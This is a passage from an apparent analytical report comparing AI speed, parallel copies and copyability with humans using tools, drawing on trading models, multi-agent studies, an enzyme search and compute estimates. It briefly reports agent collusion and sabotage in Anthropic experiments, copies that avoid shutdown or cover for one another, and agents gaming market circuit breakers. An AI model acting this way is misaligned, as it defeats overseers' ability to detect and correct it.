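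The most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI, because they can learn from the price as well and have their own signal on top. Even the humans who ignore prices earn more than the AI when there is enough random trading to make prices uninformative. A sufficient condition is

σ_z > ψσ_v / 2γ

where σ_z is the volatility of random trading, ψ is the number of human traders as a share of all traders except the random ones, σ_v is how much the asset's value varies, and γ is the cost of trading. With the values the slides use as an illustration (ψ = 0.6, and 1 for both σ_v and γ), the threshold is 0.3. When random trading is light enough, below 0.15 in the same example, the AI can beat the humans who ignore prices, but only if their signals are neither very precise nor very vague. Precise signals give the humans too much of an advantage, and vague ones put too little information into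 the price for the AI to learn from.

Dou and colleagues also prove that each AI trader's profit falls towards zero as more of them use the same learned strategy. Copies of a trader compete for the same mispriced asset, so running a hundred of them doesn't multiply profit the way running a hundred copies of a refund assistant can multiply the work done.

The humans' victory depends heavily on the assumption that only they have private information. Dou and colleagues assume this to isolate what an AI can learn from prices alone, so the result does not show that an AI with the same information as a person would earn less. The model also leaves out speed. The result does show that a good learner can lose to a worse one who has more information, and faster chips would not change that.

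Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, is more worried about whether people could still control such a market. His paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's August 2026 symposium at Jackson Hole, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), describes a scenario he calls "asymmetric understanding". AI agents have learned from human writing how people think and respond, but people cannot interpret the agents' decision rules. When prices fall for reasons people don't understand, they hesitate to buy, and the market loses the traders who would normally cushion the fall.

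He thinks circuit breakers have been useful so far but might fail against such agents. An agent could trigger a halt to lock out its rivals, or take a position in advance for when trading resumes. Switching off all AI trading could do even more damage, because it would leave hedges half-finished and remove most of the market's liquidity, which algorithms supply and human traders could not replace.

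Brunnermeier therefore proposes separate venues, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue failed, people could still trade in the human one, and using it in normal times would maintain their skills. The drawback is that each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers than a single market. He presents this as speculative preparation for a bad scenario and expects the advantages of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

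### What people gave up and what they kept

Trading supports the premise that a process can run no faster than the people who must take part in it. When firms race to make a trade, one that waited for human approval would lose every time, so each firm had a reason to remove people from its fastest decisions, whatever it thought of the effect on the market as a whole. People can change the market's rules, but they have been slow to do so. Budish, Cramton and Shim published their remedy in 2015, and six years later Aquilina and colleagues described a race that was still going on and had moved from milliseconds to microseconds and even nanoseconds. They add that the few firms that profit from the race have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

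But people own and run the winning firms, so in this report's terms the firms are tool-augmented humans. Their employees choose the strategies and write the programs, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people build narrow tools for fast tasks and keep control of the rest. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that skilled people may be these firms' most important investment in competing on speed. Having the fastest machines has mostly let these firms beat five similar firms to about £2 at a time. Investors have benefited too, since trading became cheaper overall as markets went electronic.

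High-frequency trading is weaker evidence about serial speed, because the programs react quickly but do very little reasoning. People's control over it also depends on an unusual feature of exchanges, which is that every order has to pass through one organisation's computers. That organisation can pause all the competitors at once and cancel trades afterwards, as happened to thousands of trades in May 2010.

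## Running many copies on one job

Parallelism raises throughput without making any one worker faster. Ten translators can finish a ten-chapter manual in about the time one of them needs for a single chapter.

Grace's notes in *Superintelligence 5* list three differences between adding workers and speeding one up. Adding workers helps only if they can do parts of the job at the same time. It usually requires more communication; translators sharing a job, for example, have to agree on what to call each component. Each part also takes longer than it would take one comparably faster worker.

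Grace infers that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. She considers one counterexample, that groups often combine people with different knowledge and approaches. But she doesn't count this diversity as a general advantage of groups, because a single fast system could try those approaches one after another.

In practice, running more copies of an AI is easier than speeding one up. Running one copy much faster takes unusual chips like those from Cerebras, but someone who wants fifty times the output can rent enough ordinary chips to run fifty copies.

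Copies can share a job in three main ways:

- **Repeated independent attempts.** Every copy tries the whole task, and somebody keeps a result that works.
- **Division of labor.** Each copy does a different part, and somebody fits the parts together.
- **Search over a large space.** Each copy looks through a different portion of a set of possibilities, such as the boxes in an archive, and reports what it finds. Twice as many searchers need about half the time, as long as they can recognise what they are looking for.

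### Repeated attempts

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so copies with the same task take different routes, and one may succeed where another fails. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and k the number of independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts (p = 0.05) and fifty copies try independently (k = 50), there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, in about the time of one attempt. Somebody who asked the model only once would probably see it fail and think it useless.

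The calculation goes wrong if p differs between tasks. Test results usually give an average over many tasks, and a 5% average could mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task. It could also mean that the model has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others. One attempt per task gives the same average either way, but further attempts give very different results:

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved if p = 0.05 for all | Tasks solved if p = 0.1 for half and 0 for half |
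|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

In the second case, fifty copies solve nearly every task that the model can solve, and a million copies would not solve the rest. The model's chance of solving those remaining tasks may be zero because it lacks an ability, like Vinge's fast dog, or because every copy shares the same flaw. Predicting what many copies could do therefore requires running the model many times on each task and looking at each task separately.

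Even when one of the copies succeeds, someone has to identify which one it was. If each copy has a 5% chance of being right, fifty copies produce an average of 2.5 right answers. Picking one answer at random still gives only a 5% chance of being right, the same as asking a single copy. Taking the most common answer works only if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong answer.

An unreliable check limits what the copies can achieve. Suppose 5 of 100 attempts are right, and a test accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. It would accept the 5 right answers and about 9.5 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would be right only about 34% of the time. Running 10,000 copies would not change this percentage, because accepted right and wrong answers would increase in the same proportion. A better test that accepted only 1% of wrong answers would raise it to 84%.

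Some tasks have a nearly perfect check. A program can verify a proof written in a formal language, and a password either opens a file or doesn't. But if fifty copies each write a business plan, a person probably has to judge them. At half an hour per plan, that takes 25 hours, so the human is again the slowest part of the process.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Agents can also cooperate, but this adds the communication overhead that Grace describes. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured when cooperation is worth it. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has a lead agent that assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralized team, the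 agents debate each other. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also allows some direct contact between the others.

The results depended heavily on the task. The table gives the change in the average score relative to a single agent, for the worst and the best kind of team:

| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
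| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the video game *Minecraft* | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, the centralized team raised the average score from 35% to 63%. A single agent read news and company filings one after another and didn't cover enough of them, while the team could read different kinds of documents at once. In *Minecraft*, a single agent could build a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, laying out the stone and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent, which did the crafting, was necessary, and the others used effort on messages.

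Relative to a single agent, coordination added an overhead of 58% in independent teams, 285% in centralized teams and 515% in hybrid teams. The independent teams had less overhead but left more mistakes uncaught. Kim and colleagues estimate that these teams amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent. These figures measure the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Measured by the share of tasks failed, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

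Teams tended to do worse than a single agent wherever the single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This is a rough rule, since the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in performance. The software tests used just 20 tasks per configuration, so the small losses there may be due to chance. Much stronger AI models have since replaced the ones tested, which all date from 2025 or earlier.

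More basically, Kim and colleagues gave the team and the single agent the same total budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. This is the right way to test whether dividing the work helps in itself, but it limits what the results show about speed and number, because someone who runs more copies normally adds computing power. The scores also ignore time, so a team that only matched a single agent may still have finished sooner.

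Anthropic did not hold the budget equal when it tested the research system it described in 2025. In this system, a lead agent plans the research and creates other agents that search in parallel. Each agent has its own context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, explains that these agents condense their findings for the lead agent. The lead agent can therefore draw on far more material than it could read on its own.

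A team of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 agents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, according to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* gives the example of naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the companies among its agents, while the single agent searched the companies one by one and failed.

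The team also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. According to Anthropic's figures, as summarised by the technology advisory firm Constellation Research, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from doing more work, and a single agent with the same budget might have closed part of the gap. The source of the gain matters less to somebody who can afford the tokens, because separate context windows are a practical way to use them on one question.

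ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* adds that such teams are less effective at tightly interdependent work, such as coding. Kim and colleagues likewise found small losses in software repair.

### Larger teams in 2026

Within a year, agent teams were doing large software projects anyway. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents work on the same code without active human intervention. They wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run, and it could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Writing a compiler is a much bigger job than a single repair, and it has many parts that different agents can work on. Compiling the kernel is also a demanding test with a clear result.

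In September, dozens of agents produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the agents wrote a proof in a language that a computer can check line by line. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database. This shows that a thousand agents can work on one job without their communication becoming unmanageable. It doesn't show how much the extra agents contributed, because the second team also ran a newer model.

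*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which teams of AI agents developed applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about 8, and in larger teams coordination took up a growing share of the effort. The title refers to a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. One of his reasons was that n people who all have to talk to each other form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 pairs for 8 people and nearly 500,000 for 1,000. The 2026 result is about token use, though, and a team of 20 agents may still finish earlier than a team of 8.

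The difference in size probably comes from how much the agents need to know about each other's work. A long proof consists of many smaller results, each with an exact statement. An agent can use a result without knowing how another agent proved it, and the computer rejects any incorrect proof. The parts of an application depend on each other in ways that nobody may have written down, so its developers have to talk to each other.

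Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents also produced collusion and sabotage, problems that a single agent doesn't have.

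### The 950-agent enzyme search

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Systems that resemble CRISPR attract attention because biologists turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a tool for editing genes.

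*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how AI agents, given one brief, searched for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents had a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside them, and filed 19 reports for people to read. The work took 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens.

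The discovery came from a side investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme noticed evenly spaced repeats. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Fewer than 950 copies worked at once, because that number counts sessions over the whole search. At 62 tokens per second, the speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, one copy would need about 40 days to write 215.6 million tokens. Running copies in parallel cut this to 21.5 hours, which is equivalent to about 45 copies writing without a break, or fewer if the total includes text that the agents only read.

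Working without approval at each step mattered just as much. If a scientist had spent ten minutes on each of the 3,564 families, the reviews alone would have taken about 15 working weeks, whereas reading 19 reports takes a day or two.

How much people guided the work is in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares Anthropic's statements. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the lab work. The technical report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which the human authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". These accounts are compatible if the 21.5 hours cover only the first phase, but then that figure excludes part of the work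 behind the published result.

The other dispute is about who found the system first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist on the team, first came across the enzymes in 2022. According to Bot Mutiny, he said his team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published anything. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what his team had told Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on ART.

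Bot Mutiny concludes that the reporting does not establish who found ART first or how Claude came to flag it. If people steered the search more than the announcement suggests, the agents had a smaller space to search, and the 21.5 hours are less impressive.

Some biologists doubted that this was a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington. He argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. According to the article, narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is still legitimate scientific work.

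The agents' 21.5 hours and the Copenhagen team's four years are not directly comparable, because the two groups did different jobs. The Copenhagen researchers were studying the enzymes, and nobody had asked them to scan a database as fast as possible. They also used Claude to write code, so they were themselves humans using tools, and could have run a similar search if they had had the budget and the idea.

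Anthropic's scientists have shown in the lab that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and they don't know what ART does for the virus. People carry out all the lab's experiments. Ten times as many agents might have finished the search in a few hours, but by Amdahl's law they would hardly have shortened a project that still depends on those experiments.

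## Copying a trained system

An operator can divide a job among a thousand workers by running a thousand copies of a trained model. Each copy has the same skill as the first, and the only added cost is the computer time it uses.

Copyability matters even if the copies never share a job, because it affects how fast a skill spreads and how much each additional AI worker costs. When a hospital in Leeds and a bank in Toronto use the same model, both have a system with the same abilities, and neither had to train it.

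### What the next copy costs

Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model that Cerebras ran at high speed, has about a trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). An ordinary external hard drive can hold several copies.

A new copy of a trained system usually doesn't need its own file of weights, because a "copy" is normally a session, meaning a separate run of the same weights with its own task and context. Epoch AI calculates how this works on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. At each step, the rack reads the weights from memory once and uses them for all the conversations and agents it is serving. Each of these sessions needs separate storage only for its own text, about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, which is less than a thousandth of the size of the weights. In a simplified version of the calculation, adding sessions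 raises the rack's total output until about 870 run at once. Beyond that, the total stays the same and each session gets slower.

The developer pays for training once, however many sessions follow. If training costs T, n copies share that cost and each copy costs c to run, the average cost of a copy is

T/n + c

If training a system cost $1 billion, each copy's share would be $10 million with a hundred copies and $1,000 with a million, so with enough copies, the running cost matters more. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million tokens of output from Kimi K2.6, or 5 million from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These figures include the cost of the much longer text that a coding agent reads. At those rates, an agent that writes 35 tokens per second continuously costs about $1.50 an hour with Kimi K2.6 and $7.50 with Opus 4.7.

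Training people doesn't get cheaper per person the way copying a trained system does, because every surgeon has to go through medical school. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on how people become experts. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do, while a novice has to reason it out and often does badly. The firefighter relies on mental representations of many kinds of fire, built through long practice with quick and clear feedback. An expert can describe some of this knowledge to a beginner, but the beginner still has to practise to acquire it.

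### Firms that copy their best people

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks people underestimate how much copying would change companies. His *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) describes a hypothetical firm where every job, including management, is done by AIs that can do basically anything a human can. If one of them is as good as Google's best engineer, Google can have a million copies with the same skills, judgment and unwritten know-how. Because all the copies share the cost of training, the firm can also afford to teach them things no employer would teach one person, such as every relevant academic field and every system the company runs.

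Patel expects copying to change management even more than engineering. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot directly oversee its roughly 200,000 employees, so he depends on summaries passed up through several layers of managers. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. A firm could also copy a whole team known to work well together and give each copy a different project.

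Successful companies can't copy themselves today. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations are made of people, and nobody can duplicate people or the habits they have formed together. A firm made of software could send an exact copy of itself into a new industry.

Patel is only 25% sure that this is roughly how such firms would work. The scenario also assumes AI that can replace people in every job, which is much more than copying requires. An airline with one good AI refund assistant can copy it even if AI can't do the airline's other jobs.

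People disagree about how much the millionth copy would add. Patel argues that larger populations produce more ideas, so a firm with millions of AI workers should innovate much faster. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* drew the opposite conclusion from the history of science. By their count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists had probably grown. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, since scientists cannot read and absorb everything written in their field. Another commenter, who did experiments on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries come first and that each of his own experiments had been harder than the last.

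The count was unpublished and depends on what counts as significant, so it is weak evidence for a claim this strong. But both explanations could apply to copied researchers. Faster readers would help with the first problem but not the second.

### Learning that spreads to every copy

In its summary of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence 5* lists shared memories among the software advantages of digital minds, at least for some forms of AI. People can pass on what they have learned only by describing or demonstrating it.

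A million copies that each work for one hour gain about 500 working years of experience between them. In a simple system, most of that experience would be lost, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. For example, anything an agent learns about a customer's database stays in its context and disappears when the session ends, unless the agent has saved notes that other agents can read. Developers can also train the next version of the model on records of many sessions, so that every later copy starts with the lessons from them. Training already pools learning more directly, because many copies of the model process different batches of data at the same time and the computers combine the resulting adjustments into one set of weights.

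Patel compares a future AI firm to Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. He expects a central AI to send out specialised copies and absorb what they learn, through written summaries or even direct changes to its weights. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, likewise says that if millions of digital workers could learn on the job and share the results, AI systems would accumulate knowledge much more quickly than people.

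How much the copies learn would also depend on feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites James Shanteau's 1992 comparison of professions, which listed weather forecasters and chess masters among those who perform well, and court judges, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it rained, while an intelligence analyst may never find out who was right. A million copies of a forecaster would therefore soon have many corrected mistakes to learn from, but a million copies of an analyst might still have few.

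### How many copies the world's chips can run

Copying the weights is nearly free, but each copy needs computing power for as long as it works. A simple estimate of the number of copies, N, is

N = R / r

where R is the number of tokens that all the available chips can produce per second and r is the number that one agent uses per second.

Epoch AI estimated R for about 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumed all of them ran Kimi K2.6 and that each user got at least 35 tokens per second. R depends heavily on how much text the model reads for each answer, as the table shows. The last column is R divided by 35.

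| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Total output per second (R) | Sessions at 35 tokens per second (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The middle row is close to an average request from a coding agent. Long jobs, which require an agent to keep a lot of earlier work in context, are closer to the last row. So the same chips support about forty times fewer agents on the work where a large workforce of agents would be most useful.

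The formula also shows that the same chips can run fewer agents if each runs faster. If every agent runs at 350 tokens per second instead of 35, N falls to a tenth at best. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. The same computing power could run up to about 50 million copies at human speed. The million faster copies would be better for long chains of reasoning, but the 50 million slower ones would do about as well on work that divides easily.

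A session is not the same as a worker, though. In its 2025 estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI started from an output of about 19 trillion tokens per day and tried several ways to work out how many tokens amount to a day of human work:

- A person who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. On that basis, OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers.
- GPT-5, a leading model at the time, used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. An eight-hour day then corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.
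- Another method ignores tokens and divides OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the brain's. It gives only about 100,000 workers.

Epoch AI combined the first two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that the AI can do. Its range is too wide to establish whether copies outnumber the people in a profession, but it shows that the answer depends at least as much on how efficiently a model works as on how many chips there are.

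More recent estimates are higher, partly because there are more chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with the most capable models of autumn 2026. Since agents can work nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Li and Bye do not claim that an hour of an agent's work is as good as an hour of a person's.

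Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Computing power grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a good part of the increase came from getting more agent work out of each unit of computing power.

Prices have fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell about 13-fold per year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold per year.

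A budget that pays for one copy of a given ability pays for roughly 5 to 13 copies a year later. This growth can't simply be multiplied by the growth in capacity, because better chips contribute to both. Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold per year at first, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. The test scores don't account for the cost of checking an agent's work, which matters a lot if a person does the checking.

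Copies of a model may be scarce even if they become cheaper. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold per year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. If those trends continued, the price of using the largest models would rise. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours.

Li and Bye considered the opposite problem, in which there are more agents than profitable work for them. If just a fifth of the computing power in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. By comparison, leading developers would earn about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold annually. In a shortage, copies go to whoever can pay for chips, which may well be a company whose staff use the copies as tools.

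### One flaw in every copy

Exact duplication copies mistakes too. Suppose the airline from the first section has a refund rule for missed connections that one in twenty competent readers misunderstands. If a hundred clerks learn the rule separately, about five will get it wrong. Now suppose the airline instead uses a hundred copies of a model that had the same one-in-twenty chance of misunderstanding the rule in training. The average number of bad decisions is the same, but there is a 95% chance that every copy applies the rule correctly and a 5% chance that every copy gets it wrong.

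The clerks' errors are also easier to find, because a second clerk who reviews a wrong decision will usually disagree with it, whereas a second copy of the model would probably approve it. Copies can catch each other's accidental slips, but they are much worse at catching a misunderstanding in the weights they share. Agreement among a hundred copies is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who learned separately.

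People also share flaws, for instance when they all learned from the same faulty manual. The airline could have a different developer's model review the decisions, which helps to the extent that the second model makes different mistakes. It may not, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods.

At Knight Capital, a fault spread from one server to the other seven. A flaw in an AI model could be copied to thousands of organisations before anyone noticed it, and an attacker who found an input that deceived one copy could try it on all the others.

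Repairs spread as easily as mistakes. Once the airline has found the misunderstanding, it can correct every copy with one new instruction or one new version of the model, whereas it would have to retrain its clerks one by one. So copying is most dangerous when a flaw does its damage before anyone notices, and much less so when people catch mistakes early and can undo them.

### Same weights, different goals

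*Superintelligence 5* also lists well-aligned goals among copies as one of the advantages Bostrom identifies. Human organisations spend a lot of effort on the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting employees to pursue the organisation's interests instead of their own. Patel expects this problem to disappear inside a firm of copies, which could then follow a single plan more closely than any large company can today.

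Copies of a model can pursue different goals even though their weights are identical, because a model's behaviour also depends on its context, and copies with different jobs have different contexts. If a company tells one copy to get the largest possible budget for its phones and another to do the same for its laptops, the two will compete. Copies would also conflict if a goal in their weights referred to the copy itself, such as finishing its own task or avoiding being switched off. Two copies with that goal would pursue different outcomes, just as two equally selfish people do.

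The copies' contexts also diverge as they work. After a week, an agent that has read thousands of angry letters from customers and one that has read only the company's accounts may disagree about how generous refunds should be. If developers also train specialised copies separately, as Patel imagines, their weights will differ too. The collusion and sabotage in Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents suggest that a shared origin is not enough to keep agents working together as their owner intends.

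Even copies that agreed perfectly could be a problem for their owner, because they might agree on the wrong goal, and then no copy would have a reason to report the others. Patel himself thinks the principal-agent problem would get worse in one place, between the AIs that run the firm and its shareholders. The AIs would know everything that happens in the company, while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

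## What "equal judgment" means and whether it holds

The premise of equal judgment is that an AI and a human with tools make single decisions equally well. But judgment can also be measured per hour of work or per finished project, and the choice of measure affects which of them does better.

### Equal per decision, per hour or per project

Suppose an analyst writes a market report in eight hours, and an AI works ten times faster. The report requires 50 decisions, such as which figures to trust, and any bad decision spoils it.

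If the AI and the analyst each get 99% of decisions right, each has about a 60% chance of producing a sound report (0.99 to the power of 50). The AI finishes in 48 minutes, so it can write ten reports in the analyst's day or spend the rest of the day improving one.

If an AI and a human analyst have equal judgment per hour, their reports are equally good after each has worked for eight hours. This comparison already includes the AI's speed, since the AI may have needed ten drafts to match the analyst's one, so speed gives it no further advantage on a single report. The AI could still be the better choice because it is cheaper or easier to copy.

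If the two workers have equal judgment per finished project, a client finds their reports equally good, however long each took. The faster worker is then better overall.

An analyst and an AI that are equally good at each decision may not be equally good at a whole project, because people go back and correct themselves. If the analyst later catches half of her bad decisions and the AI catches none of its own, her chance of a sound report rises to 78%, while the AI's stays at 60%.

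Tests of AI also give different results depending on whether they use set tasks or whole projects. OpenAI's GDPval uses set tasks from a wide range of occupations, and its model GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on them, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that the economic effects remained muted. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. The best agent at the benchmark's release did so on 2.5%.

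### How time turns into quality

An AI whose judgment on each decision is only equal to a human's may still get better results because it is faster. Bostrom compares the direct and indirect reach of three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes direct reach as the tasks that a form is especially good at, and indirect reach as what it could ultimately accomplish. A fast mind with ordinary ideas has a limited direct reach. But Bostrom thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach because each could eventually lead to the others, though this claim doesn't specify how long that would take.

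Chess offers a measurable example on a much smaller scale. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning in a given position. A search program can then explore the suggested moves and the opponent's replies, and apply the network to the resulting positions. The network's weights are the same at every search setting, so the results show how more thinking affects a player whose judgment of each position stays the same. Playing strength is measured in Elo points, a scale on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91%.

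| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

These ratings come from games against the chess program Stockfish, so they aren't directly comparable with human ratings. They imply that the network without search would score about one point in 10,000 games against the same network with 100,000 searches per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less. But returns diminish quickly, and the last tenfold increase in search would raise the expected score against the previous setting only from 50% to 69%.

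*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found a steadier relationship in computer chess from 1957 to 2019, with a gain of about 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Part of that gain may be due to better programs, since programs also improved over those decades. Even at this rate, an AI that thinks a million times faster than an otherwise equal rival would gain only about 1,450 points, which is an enormous advantage in chess but far less than a millionfold improvement.

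*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) analysed more than 80,000 moves by professional chess players and found that faster moves were better on average, even after accounting for the difficulty of the position. The paper's explanation is that players stop thinking when they see a clearly good move and continue when they are still unsure. Among moves that took equally long, players with more time left on the clock chose better ones. Slow decisions can therefore be worse on average even if extra time helps with each of them, so a simple comparison of fast and slow work can be misleading.

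### Equal time for people and agents

Chess unusually favours fast thinkers because the rules let a program test a move by playing out the moves that follow. AI research is a harder case, and several studies have given agents a fixed amount of time to do it.

In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced RE-Bench, a set of seven automatically scored problems in machine-learning engineering. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that the human experts had eight hours per problem and were told to score as high as they could. This tests whether AI equals humans per hour of work. The experts could use AI tools, so METR was comparing AI with humans who use tools.

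Agents have since overtaken people on some tasks of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which agents beat expert humans at making small language models train more efficiently and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In each case, a program could score every attempt.

Automatic scoring lets an agent use its time well. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents must write training tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for another model. When the agent Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. It needed the time to test its drafts on the other model and adjust them, because it could not judge their difficulty by reasoning alone.

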